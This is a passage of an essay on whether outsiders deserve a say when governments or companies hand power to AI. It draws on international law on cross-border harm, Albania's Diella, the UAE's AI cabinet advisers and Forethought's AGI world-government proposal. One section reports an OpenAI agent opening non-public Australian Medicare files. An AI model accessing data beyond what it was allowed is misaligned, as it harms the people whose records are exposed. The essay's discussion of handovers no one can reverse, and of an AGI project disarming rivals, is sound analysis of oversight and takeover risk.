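Argentina gained little from winning on procedure. According to the court's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the judges found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, but by eleven to three that it had not broken its duties to protect the river. Uruguay should have waited while the negotiations lasted, but it was free to build once they failed in February 2006. The court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill or pay compensation, and treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy.

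This precedent is discouraging for B because A might skip every step, complete the handover, lose in court years later and owe B only an acknowledgement that it had acted wrongly. In a worse case than Argentina's, a court could order a country to close a mill, but a similar order to A would achieve nothing if nobody could take back control of the grid.

The people living along the river had even less legal protection. Argentina argued that Uruguay had a duty to consult them, but the court found no such duty in the documents Argentina cited. Uruguay had, however, held a public hearing at Fray Bentos in December 2004, where people from both countries submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns.

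### Notice without a veto

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) set out these duties in more detail. The Commission is a body of lawyers that helps the United Nations General Assembly codify and develop international law. The articles cover activities that international law permits but that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences".

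The Commission measures risk by combining the probability of an accident with the size of the harm, and it expressly includes a low probability of disaster. C's small chance of a severe failure should therefore count as a significant risk, even though C has no border with A. A state cannot plead ignorance of a danger that a properly informed observer would have seen, but it is generally not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

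If the articles applied to the handover, A's government would have to do the following:

1. Assess the possible harm to B and C before authorising the handover.
2. Notify their governments of any significant risk and send them the technical information behind the assessment.
3. Wait up to six months for their replies before it decides.
4. Consult them, if any of the governments asks, on how to prevent or reduce the harm.
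5. Inform the people likely to be affected, including those in B and C, and find out their views.

The consultations must be genuine. The governments should weigh the benefits to A against the danger to its neighbours, and consider whether A could get similar results more safely. One obvious option is to give the same AI system a contract that A could cancel.

But the Commission denies the neighbours a veto. If the talks fail, A may go ahead as long as it takes their interests into account. The Commission chose this rule because a neighbour could otherwise block a project by negotiating in bad faith. The concern is fair, since B might reject every version of A's plan simply to keep its cheap electricity. However, the rule makes no exception for projects that nobody can undo. Whether anyone could repair the harm is only one of several factors for the governments to weigh.

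Article 14 also lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. For an AI system, this might cover much of what B needs to judge the danger, such as safety test results and the system's instructions. A would still have to cooperate in good faith and disclose as much as it could, for instance a general description of the risk.

The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only took note of them. B could therefore rely on them only where they match customary law or another binding rule. The Pulp Mills judgment firmly supports the duty to assess. The duty to ask the foreign public for its views has much weaker support, because Argentina cited the article on that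 duty and the court found no legal obligation in it.

### The climate opinion of 2025

In July 2025 the court again considered the duty to prevent harm, this time for climate change, a danger that every country helps to create. The General Assembly had asked what states must do about it and what follows if they fail, including for people of present and future generations. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* describes the court's answer, which all fifteen judges supported, as authoritative but not legally binding.

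The court rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties displaced the older customary duty. A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* explains that even states outside those treaties must prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard of diligence is stringent. According to *Climate*, a summary from the United Nations information centre UNRIC, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of states to safeguard the climate* (2025) adds that governments may have to regulate private companies to meet their climate targets.

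If the same reasoning applies to AI, A could not avoid its duties by staying out of an AI treaty or by waiting for proof that the system was dangerous. The court also held that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* explains that an uninjured state can therefore demand an end to a breach, though it cannot claim compensation for itself. On that basis, a distant country D could object to A's handover on C's behalf.

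The comparison has limits, because the court was discussing a climate that all countries share. A's grid serves two countries, and a fault in it might affect no other country. A superintelligent system that could endanger people everywhere would be a much closer parallel.

### A hearing for the foreign public

The Espoo Convention of 1991, a treaty on environmental assessment, comes closest to giving foreigners themselves a say. It applies mainly to a list of projects that includes oil refineries, large power stations and nuclear plants. If such a project is likely to cause significant harm abroad, the government planning it must notify the country at risk and give people there an opportunity equivalent to its own public's to take part in the assessment. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary that the assessment must identify gaps in knowledge and, where appropriate, describe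 reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. The government must take the comments it receives into account, but it still makes the decision.

The duty to consult other countries can depend on the word "likely", as it did for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England. Britain approved the plant in March 2013 without notifying other countries under the convention, because it thought significant effects abroad were unlikely. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged the approval in the English courts. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in 2014, accepting that a severe accident was too improbable to require consultation abroad.

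In 2016 the convention's compliance committee reached the opposite conclusion, finding that Britain should have notified the countries that a major accident might affect, because nobody could rule out significant harm there. It recommended that Britain ask them whether notification would still be useful. A German member of parliament, Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, had also complained under the Aarhus Convention, a separate treaty on public participation. In 2017 its compliance committee found that Britain had not given people in Germany a reasonable chance to learn about the project and take part, but construction went ahead despite both findings.

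The English judges looked mainly at likelihood, while the Espoo committee gave more weight to severity. Whether C belongs in A's electorate also depends on which reading is used. But Espoo would give C's people only the right to comment, which is much less than a vote. Even that right would be hard to use against an AI system, because software is not on Espoo's list of covered activities, although governments can agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed.

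The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The treaty requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Where appropriate, they must take account of the views of people whose rights may be at stake, and the wording doesn't exclude foreigners. The treaty also asks governments to share relevant information, but it gives B no right to be told about A's handover in advance or to be consulted on it.

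The convention also does not settle how far governments must protect the rights of people abroad. Human rights treaties mostly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate case that six young people in Portugal had brought against more than thirty countries. It held that, of those countries, only Portugal had jurisdiction over them. A patient in B might face the same objection if she sued A over a power cut, though a system that can switch off her electricity affects her more directly than another country's emissions do.

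### Would A's handover count?

Whether the 2001 articles would cover the handover depends on which part of it one considers.

| Part of A's plan | Is there physical harm abroad? | Would the 2001 articles apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails and cuts off hospitals in B | yes | probably |
| The system changes interest rates | no | no |
| The system turns away travellers | not as a rule | probably not |
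| A severe failure reaches C | depends on the kind of failure | yes if it spreads through power networks, no if it is a financial collapse |

The Commission excluded harm from monetary and socio-economic policies to keep the subject manageable. The articles therefore don't protect B's people if the AI system ruins their savings, though this may hurt them as much as a blackout would.

The articles seem to cover the grid even when an AI system runs it. A might argue that they don't, because the AI system only produces instructions. But the activity is running a high-voltage network, which is as physical as running a smelter, and the AI system is a new way of doing it. The Commission lists the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity as a major change that may need fresh authorisation.

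The case is harder if the system harms B deliberately. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion, because that risk comes from the nature of the materials, but not the possible use of the weapons in a war. If the AI system cut off B's power to win a dispute over prices, A could compare this to firing the weapons. But firing them takes a later human decision, which a government can control. If A has given up control of the system, no such decision remains, and the danger comes from the nature of what A set up. The accidental explosion is therefore probably the better comparison.

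Many of the harms that concern writers on AI fit the articles badly. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection programs that were trained on data from rich countries and misdiagnose patients elsewhere. The patients may die, but the harm reaches them through a hospital that chose to use the program, and no physical substance such as smoke or water crosses the border.

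### Private developers and proof of harm

A state is not automatically responsible for everything a company does. In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice required states to be vigilant in enforcing the rules and monitoring private operators. If a company in A released a dangerous system despite good rules that officials enforced properly, A might owe B nothing. B would have a much better case if officials knew of the danger and did nothing.

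The position changes if A gives a company public powers. Under separate articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission also adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for an entity that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. A company running A's border control would be such an entity. A would gain little by arguing that the AI system itself is neither a person nor an entity, because for the purposes of preventing harm, the Commission treats an activity's location on a state's territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. A would therefore still have duties to B after losing the power to carry them out.

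B would also need to show that A's decision caused its losses. Suppose a hospital in B loses power during a storm. A blames the storm, B blames the AI system, and the operating records are in A. The climate opinion requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, a standard Mondaq describes as flexible enough for the cumulative and diffuse nature of climate change. That flexibility could help B, but it would still need the records. Oweke argues that differences between countries' AI rules make it harder to agree on who is responsible when harm crosses a border.

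These difficulties mostly concern compensation. The duties to assess, notify and consult depend on a risk, so B can invoke them without waiting for a blackout or proving what caused it. They may even apply to a gradual handover with no single large decision. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, at which point the articles begin to apply to its operation. Similarly, a grid that A automated one contract at a time could come under the articles once the risk to B became significant.

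### When A needs B's consent

The general law on cross-border harm does not require A to obtain B's consent before taking a risk, but other rules make consent necessary in some cases. A cannot create new duties for B without B's consent. If the two countries have a treaty on the grid, A normally cannot change its terms alone. If A and C had promised in a treaty to supply B's hospitals, and had meant the promise to be irrevocable, Article 37 of the Vienna Convention would prevent them from withdrawing it without B's consent, even though B never joined the treaty.

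A also needs permission to exercise its power on B's territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held this in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A therefore could not let the AI system enforce its orders on engineers in B unless B agreed. But this rule protects B's people only as well as their government does. If B's ministers accepted the system in return for cheap electricity, their consent would normally be valid in international law, even though 70% of B's voters oppose the handover.

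B would then need a court to decide its claim. The arbitrators in the smelter case could act because both governments had agreed to arbitration, and Argentina could sue because the river treaty allowed it. Without a similar agreement, no international court could decide B's claim if A refused to appear.

B's best legal argument may be that the handover is permanent. The duty to prevent harm continues after a project begins. Under the 2001 articles, a government must act if an operator breaks the terms of its authorisation, if necessary by ending the authorisation. It must also be ready to suspend a project for a reasonable period, where appropriate, if a neighbour that received no notice asks during consultations. A could do neither after a permanent handover. So A may adopt an AI system without B's consent, but arguably may not give up the power to stop that system.

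This is an inference from rules written for factories and dams, and A could dispute it. Due diligence requires reasonable efforts, not success, and A might argue that an AI system watches the grid more carefully than any ministry could. It could add that governments already do things they can't fully reverse, such as creating nuclear waste. But a government can still repair a leaking waste store or move its contents. If the AI system began to fail, A's government could warn B but could not switch the system off.

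## Records of governments and companies widening AI's powers

No country or company appears to have ceded control to AI yet in the way country A does in the worked case. Albania presented an AI system as a minister in September 2025, and the United Arab Emirates has put AI advisers beside its cabinet, but as far as the public record shows, people can still overrule these systems or stop using them. Both cases show who makes such decisions in practice and how little part outsiders have in them.

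| | Country A | Albania | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | voters, in a referendum | the prime minister and president | the prime minister and cabinet |
| What the AI system does | runs the grid, currency and borders | helps citizens use online services, with its role in tenders still unclear | advises ministers and helps to issue decisions |
| Who can take the power back | nobody | the prime minister | the cabinet |
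| Outsiders most exposed | people in B and C | foreign companies bidding for contracts | foreign residents |
| Did anyone ask them? | no | no sign of it | no sign of it |

### Albania's virtual minister

Shortly before his fourth term began, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website that helped people get official documents. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and the government gave no details of how people would supervise it. Corruption in public contracts is one of the main obstacles to Albania joining the European Union, which it hopes to do by 2030.

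Awarding every tender would give Diella real public power, because it would decide which companies get the state's money. But in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), Rama also describes the plan more modestly. He says the government is delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. The two descriptions conflict, because awarding a contract is a final decision.

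The legal documents are closer to the modest version. In September 2025 the president issued decrees that appointed Rama and his ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Parliament approved the government on 18 September. Albanians had elected that parliament in May, months before Rama announced Diella's appointment, and they never voted on Diella itself.

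Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges refused. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's statement, which considers three possible grounds for hearing the case:

1. The court can review general rules made by public bodies, but the decrees only gave a task to one person, the prime minister.
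2. It can settle disputes between public bodies over their powers, but the members of parliament were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one.
3. It can review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found no actual office-holder to review.

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges found that Diella is a platform without legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet, so Albania legally has no AI minister.

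Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. They seem to have noticed a weakness in the majority's approach. If a program is not legally a minister, nobody can challenge its eligibility to be one, so a government can keep using the title without having to defend it.

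The majority did set some limits on government use of AI. It held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, which belong to the officials who hold them by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the judges' conditions, which include a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. The official remains responsible and cannot blame the technology.

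Under these principles, a government could not carry out A's plan by decree. But a country can amend its constitution, and Albania's parliament can do so with the votes of two thirds of its members. The principles therefore protect people less from a government determined to hand over control than from one that would do so carelessly.

They may not stop a gradual one either. Suppose an official has to approve 40 tender evaluations in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 12 minutes for each, too little to check hundreds of pages of bids. If she signs whatever the system recommends, she is still legally responsible, but the system is in effect choosing the winners. The human oversight required by the court would be a real check only if she had the time and knowledge to disagree.

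Diella has not reached that point. In September 2026, the Spanish news agency EFE reported that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found it still unclear what Diella does in public tenders (ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo*, 2026). The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was in development and that its technical specifications were only just finished. For now Diella looks more like a spokesperson than a buyer. In November the avatar presented a procurement reform by video message, as 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported.

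The same EFE report describes a criminal investigation into the state agency that built and runs Diella. Prosecutors allege that its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, and they have charged the agency's director. Nothing suggests that anyone used Diella to do so. Rama argues that technology can't be influenced by friends or favors, but the people who write its instructions may be. If they require bidders to have ten years' experience with one company's product, even an impartial system will choose that company.

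A foreign company that lost a contract this way would be a fairly ordinary kind of outsider, with no vote in Albania but with interests at stake and some claim to a fair procedure. Albanians are also outsiders to decisions made by Microsoft and OpenAI, whose technology Diella uses. If either company withdrew its product or changed how the product behaved, Albania's government could complain as a customer, but its voters would have had no part in the decision. A country can keep full legal control of an AI system and still depend on choices made abroad.

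### Advisers to the Emirati cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. An advisory member has no vote, so the system would have fewer formal powers than Rama first promised Diella. It is unclear whether the system took up its role on time.

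According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026), Sheikh Mohammed launched the "Cabinet AI Advisor" on 2 September 2026. It consists of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and laws, assess their likely effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. They also track whether decisions are carried out. In *Emirati experts* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, a specialist in a government training programme says that such systems will not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. His view fits the name "Advisor", but it is an opinion with no legal force.

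On the same day, the cabinet approved a system for issuing decisions with the support of AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves. This system may matter more than the advisers. The announcement, as Khaleej Times reported it, mentions a "governed framework" but does not specify whether a minister must approve each decision before it takes effect. If the agents prepared 200 decisions a day and the minister had time to examine ten, requiring her approval would leave 190 waiting, while letting decisions take effect unless she objected would make 190 official without anyone having read them. The law could describe the agents as supporting her in either case.

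In April 2026 the UAE government planned to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council as Ministerial Council* (2026) describes the aim as "more autonomous execution and decision-making". A ministerial council supervises the change and also reviews legislation and policy in fields that include health, housing and energy. On 13 October the council discussed connecting ministries to a shared technical system called FedAI and introducing the agents in phases, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026). The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that the government presented FedAI after a cabinet meeting on 25 November, promising the "fastest, most efficient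 government".

A cabinet that approved the system can formally cancel it, but doing so may become harder in practice. A ministry might have 500 clerks who each handle 20 permits a day, or 10,000 in total, and then introduce AI agents and keep only 50 clerks. If the agents later make serious mistakes, the minister can switch them off at once, but the remaining clerks can handle only 1,000 permits a day, so nine in ten applicants will have to wait. She might reasonably tolerate many mistakes before doing that. Keeping extra clerks would be expensive, but it would preserve her ability to reverse the decision.

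Outsiders can also live inside the country, as they do in the Emirates. Roughly nine in ten residents there are foreign nationals, who live under the country's laws and use its services but cannot vote. The all-subjected principle gives them about as strong a claim to a say as anyone could have. The affinity principle might exclude many of them, even though some have lived there all their lives.

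Citizens have little more control. The Federal National Council, the nearest thing to a parliament, is mainly advisory. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members and select the electoral college that chooses the rest. The Emirati government cannot point to a fair vote of its own people, as A could in answering B. It might say that its people trust it and that its services work well, but even if both were true, residents would have no way to stop the plan if they came to dislike it.

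### Why a company has no demos

A company can widen what AI does without asking any government. Neither its shareholders, its board nor its users are a demos for decisions that affect the public. The company can still look like a small democracy, because its shareholders vote, its board debates and its users agree to its terms.

Shareholders' votes are counted by share. If one investor owns 51% of a company and 100,000 people own the rest, the investor can outvote all of them. This may be a sensible way to protect investments, since people who put in more money have more to lose. It makes much less sense when the company decides something for people who own no shares, such as whether an AI system will control their savings. The board doesn't solve this problem, because shareholders elect it and customers can't dismiss it.

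Users seem a better candidate, since there may be a billion of them and the company's choices affect them directly. But each user decides only whether to use the service. Accepting the terms makes a contract with the company but gives users no say in what the terms should be. Many of the people affected aren't users. If an employer buys software that rejects a woman's job application, the customer is the employer, and she may never learn which program was used.

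From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its rules, but the result bound the company only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the latest changes. Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result would have required about 300 million votes. The company went ahead with the changes, one of which abolished the voting system. Facebook itself had chosen who could vote, what they voted on and the turnout required.

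In a democracy, voters who dislike what a company does with AI can elect politicians who will forbid it. A defender of companies might therefore say that they don't need a demos, because they operate under laws that democratic governments make. This is a fair answer to voters in the company's home country, but not to B's people if the company is based in A. A law that allows a company to sell its product also does not authorise it to make public decisions for other people.

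Erman and Furendal (2024) argue in *The democratization of global AI governance and the role of tech companies* that whether tech companies' involvement makes AI governance more democratic depends on what kind of authority they have. Citizens have little influence over global institutions, which are several steps removed from their elected governments, so some theorists look to charities and campaign groups to speak for them. In AI, however, the most prominent organisations outside government are the companies that build it.

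Erman and Furendal distinguish three kinds of authority. An organisation has epistemic authority if others trust it to judge what counts as knowledge, as officials do when they rely on a laboratory's research to write regulations. It has market authority if its economic weight lets it influence decisions. It has moral authority if, like the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, its mission is to promote goals that people generally think are good. AI companies have a great deal of epistemic and market authority, but neither gives them the right to decide for other people, just as being rich and employing good economists doesn't give a bank the right to set a country's taxes.

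To decide on others' behalf, an organisation must be what they call a democratic agent, meaning that someone has authorised it in the right way. Voters can authorise it directly, as EU citizens do when they elect the European Parliament, or elected bodies can do so indirectly, as member governments do when they appoint the European Commission. Neither voters nor elected bodies have authorised the AI companies. Even a company that faithfully passed on the public's worries to regulators would not qualify, because the public never gave it that job.

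Companies can still be "agents of democracy", meaning organisations that support values such as openness and accountability. For example, a company that published its safety tests in full would help B's government judge a system whose effects it might have to accept. Erman and Furendal add that such commitments may be mere advertising, and that even sincere ones do not make the company a representative.

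The argument seems right about companies as they are, but it is less clear that a company could never become a democratic agent. Erman and Furendal note that the Geneva Conventions give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor the law of war. If states can authorise a private humanitarian organisation, they could presumably authorise a company too, perhaps to run safety tests under public supervision. Erman and Furendal think the prospects are poor because companies with market authority answer to the market, but their doubt rests on a prediction about how companies behave, not on what authorisation means.

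Suppose A's parliament authorises a company to run the shared grid. The company then has a mandate from A's voters but none from B's. Erman and Furendal hold that the people whom AI affects should decide its goals together, which would include B. Their distinction between kinds of authority helps identify a company that claims to speak for the public without any authorisation, but it doesn't resolve the boundary problem of whether A's authorisation is enough or B's is also needed.

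### A duty to all humanity

OpenAI is a good test of this argument because its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, and it later created a commercial arm to raise money. In late 2024 it proposed a new structure that would have ended the non-profit's control over the business.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, examined its restructuring plan. American states supervise charities partly because the beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to protect themselves. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring in October. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a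 stated public purpose. The non-profit received about 26% of the corporation's shares and the power to appoint its directors, while Microsoft held about 27%.

Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan, on conditions. The directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. These constraints show that public officials can change what a powerful company does. The restructuring concerned which people would control the company, so it didn't transfer power to an AI system either.

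It is harder to see how humanity took part. The states that elect the two attorneys general together have about 40 million residents, or roughly 0.5% of the world's population. The attorneys general may have worked conscientiously, but a person in Kenya or Brazil could not vote for either of them and had no formal part in the review. She also could not sue if she thought OpenAI had neglected its mission, because usually only an attorney general can go to court to enforce a charity's duty to the public.

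OpenAI's duty is therefore like a promise by A's ministers to consider B's interests, except that the two states have given OpenAI's duty some legal force. But the directors decide what counts as benefiting humanity. If they concluded that people would be better off with an AI system running their public services, the mission would not obviously forbid it, even if most of those people objected.

### Across a border without a decision

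Outsiders can also be exposed to an AI system that nobody chose to put in charge of anything. SBS News reported in September that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files in June 2026 on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia learned of it only after a delay. The Straits Times covered the hearing that followed in Sydney in October.

No voters, ministers or directors had decided to give an AI system access to Australian health records, let alone authority over them, so this was not a case of ceding control. The incident shows that an agent run by an American company can reach a public service in another country, and that those responsible for the service may not hear about it promptly. International duties to notify neighbours of a danger apply to states, not companies.

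Prompt notice would have helped Australians even if they had no vote on how OpenAI trains or tests its agents. An agency that knows somebody has opened its files can check what they contained, close the security gap and warn anyone whose details were in them. Each week of delay makes this harder. The demand for prompt notice is also modest enough that even someone who rejects every version of the all-affected principle could accept it.

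Foreigners can be equally exposed to a system that a government adopted on purpose. Oweke writes that AI helps European border and asylum officials check identities, assess whether an applicant's story is credible and detect lies. If it wrongly marks someone as dishonest, officials may send her back to a country where she faces persecution. These systems affect asylum seekers most directly, but asylum seekers have no vote in the country that decides their claims.

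A government that uses AI in asylum cases could abandon the system next year, so it has not ceded control. But that would not help someone it had already deported to a place where the police were waiting for her. The argument against irreversible handovers should therefore not reassure us too much about reversible ones, which may still do irreversible harm. The important safeguard for the asylum seeker is a person who can examine her case properly before the government deports her.

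### Rules made by a few for many

Governments have begun to set terms for the companies that build the most powerful systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, the Associated Press reported. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

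In Erman and Furendal's terms, only one of the seven signatories was a democratic agent. American voters had elected the president, but nobody had authorised the companies to write public rules, and this accord concerned their own conduct. Neither Congress nor other countries had formal input. A defender could reply that a voluntary promise needs no mandate. If a factory owner promises to install a better filter, his neighbours have no reason to complain that they were left out of the agreement.

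That reply works as long as the promise only adds protection, as outside audits might for people in B, whoever agreed to them. It works less well if the accord replaces a law that would have protected them better, or if governments elsewhere come to treat it as the normal standard. People in B would then have a reason to object, because the parties to the accord would have decided how much risk to impose on them. The value of an audit also depends on who can read it. If only the company's directors see it, a foreign government will know that someone checked the system but not what they found.

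Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The two countries contain a little over a fifth of the world's people, and China's government does not face competitive elections. The governments of nearly four fifths of humanity therefore took no part in the dialogue, but that doesn't make it illegitimate. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals to reduce the danger of accidental nuclear war. They did so without asking other countries, and waiting for every country to approve would have been foolish.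 Two rivals who agree to warn each other of danger impose nothing on outsiders and may well protect them.

The position would change if the United States and China agreed in their talks that no other country should build AI systems above a certain level of ability. They could say that this protected the whole world, and they might be right. But other countries would have to give up something that the two kept for themselves, under a rule they had no part in writing. Those countries would have no legal duty to follow the rule, though the United States and China might control enough of the supply of advanced chips to impose it anyway.

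## Procedures for giving outsiders a say

A government that agrees to give outsiders a say still has to choose how to count them. In the table below, nobody in A, B or C changes their mind from one row to the next, but the result changes several times.

| Rule | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 57 of 100 million (57%) | passes |
| A majority overall and in each of the three places | 57% overall; A 60%, B 30%, C 70% | fails in B |
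| Agreement of 55% of the places, with 65% of the voters between them | A and C agree, with 70% of the voters | passes |
| Votes weighted 10 in A, 5 in B and 1 in C | 147 of 310 million (47.4%) | fails |
| Votes weighted 10 in A, 3 in B and 1 in C | 129 of 250 million (51.6%) | passes |

### Double majorities

A double majority requires a majority of all voters and a majority in each country or region. This rule protects B, whose people oppose the plan by more than two to one, however many people in C want it. But it also means that just over 15 million opponents in B could defeat a plan that the other 85 million people supported. In A, just over 5 million could do it, because a smaller place needs fewer opponents to block a plan.

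The Council of the European Union passes most of its laws under a looser rule, which requires the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In the worked case, this rule lets A and C pass the plan over B's objection. One country can no longer block the others, but B loses the protection it wanted.

### Weighting votes by what people stand to lose

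Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Their rule answers the complaint that C's voters, who have the least at risk, can decide for everyone else. Suppose each vote counts 10 in A, 5 in B and 1 in C. The yes votes are then worth 60 million in A, 45 million in B and 42 million in C. The total is 147 million out of 310 million, so the plan fails.

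But the result depends on the weights. If B's votes count 3 instead of 5, the plan passes. It also passes if B keeps its 5 and C's votes count 2 instead of 1. An official in A could defend the lower figure for B by saying that B's people will mostly just pay more for electricity. An official in C could defend the higher figure for C by pointing to the 6,000 expected deaths there. Neither official would be obviously wrong, but each would be deciding the vote by choosing the weight.

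Weights of 10, 5 and 1 may be fairer than a boundary, which is a crude set of weights in which members count 1 and everyone else counts 0. But someone still has to choose the weights, and a vote on them would need an electorate with weights of its own, so Whelan's regress applies here too.

Even a formula agreed before anyone proposes a handover can give people votes out of proportion to their stakes. The three places could, for example, weight votes about the grid by how much electricity each place takes from it. If A and B each took half, support would be 45% and the plan would fail. C would have no votes because it takes no electricity, even though it faces the danger of a disaster. The formula would also give every voter in B the same weight, though a dialysis patient has far more at stake than someone with solar panels and a battery.

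Governments could instead appoint arbitrators to set the weights, as Canada and the United States did to settle the smelter dispute. That would end the regress in practice, but only if A and B both agreed to the arbitrators. B would therefore need something like a veto before the arbitrators could decide how much weight its votes should have.

### A coalition of democracies

Weighted votes also appear in a proposal for a much larger decision. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI turned into a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide which instructions the AGI followed. If the AGI soon led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every army and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Whether to share power would then be the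 project's own choice. Forethought calls the scenario speculative and its recommendations weakly held, and says that other considerations could outweigh them. It favours four arrangements in particular:

- A coalition of democratic governments should run the project, rather than a company, a single country or all countries together.
- Each member should have a fixed number of votes, weighted so that small countries do not count as much as the United States.
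- The arrangement should expire after a set number of years, under a binding agreement to renegotiate it.
- Countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty.

The votes would be fixed because populations could grow very fast after AGI, whether through digital citizens or artificial wombs. Suppose A and B start with 10 and 30 votes, one for each million voters. If A then created 50 million digital citizens, allocating votes by population would give it 60 votes out of 90, while fixed votes would leave it with 10 out of 40. But fixed votes also wouldn't adjust to ordinary population changes. If A shrank to 5 million voters and B grew to 60 million, a voter in A would have four times the power of a voter in B. This tension, which Forethought acknowledges, is one reason to prefer a temporary arrangement.

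Forethought's first argument against including every country is that this would probably be unfeasible. The United States would have to give up a great deal of power, and pressure for global democracy might lead it to go ahead alone. This is plausible, but it concerns what the strongest party will accept. A could likewise tell B that it would rather build its own grid than share control of the existing one. That might give B a good reason to accept A's offer, but it wouldn't show that B had no claim to more.

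The list of likely members has a similar basis. A footnoted version of the note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, names the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Each is on the list because it leads in AI, is a close ally of a country that does, or makes something essential for producing chips. By this standard, B would get a seat if it made the turbines for A's power stations, but not because its hospitals depended on those power stations.

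### One order of magnitude

The eight countries have about 750 million people, or 9% of the world's population. Forethought argues that including the other 91% would add fairly little to the range of moral views behind the project. Going from one ruler to 100 million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion is "only an order of magnitude".

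The arithmetic is right, and it supports the claim that a coalition of democracies would be a vast improvement on a dictator, but it doesn't show that the last step is small. Going from A's 10 million voters to all 100 million in A, B and C is also one order of magnitude, yet that step brings in everyone who could object from outside. If the project ruled a person in Nigeria, that person would have the same complaint whether the coalition represented 9% of humanity or 90%. The measure is doubtful even for moral diversity, because it counts people rather than views. Another 100 million Americans would probably add less variety than 100 million Indonesians.

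Forethought also says that neither arrangement would represent future people, animals or digital minds, who make up most of the beings that matter morally. That may be true, but the difficulty of representing future people doesn't justify excluding living adults, who could vote now.

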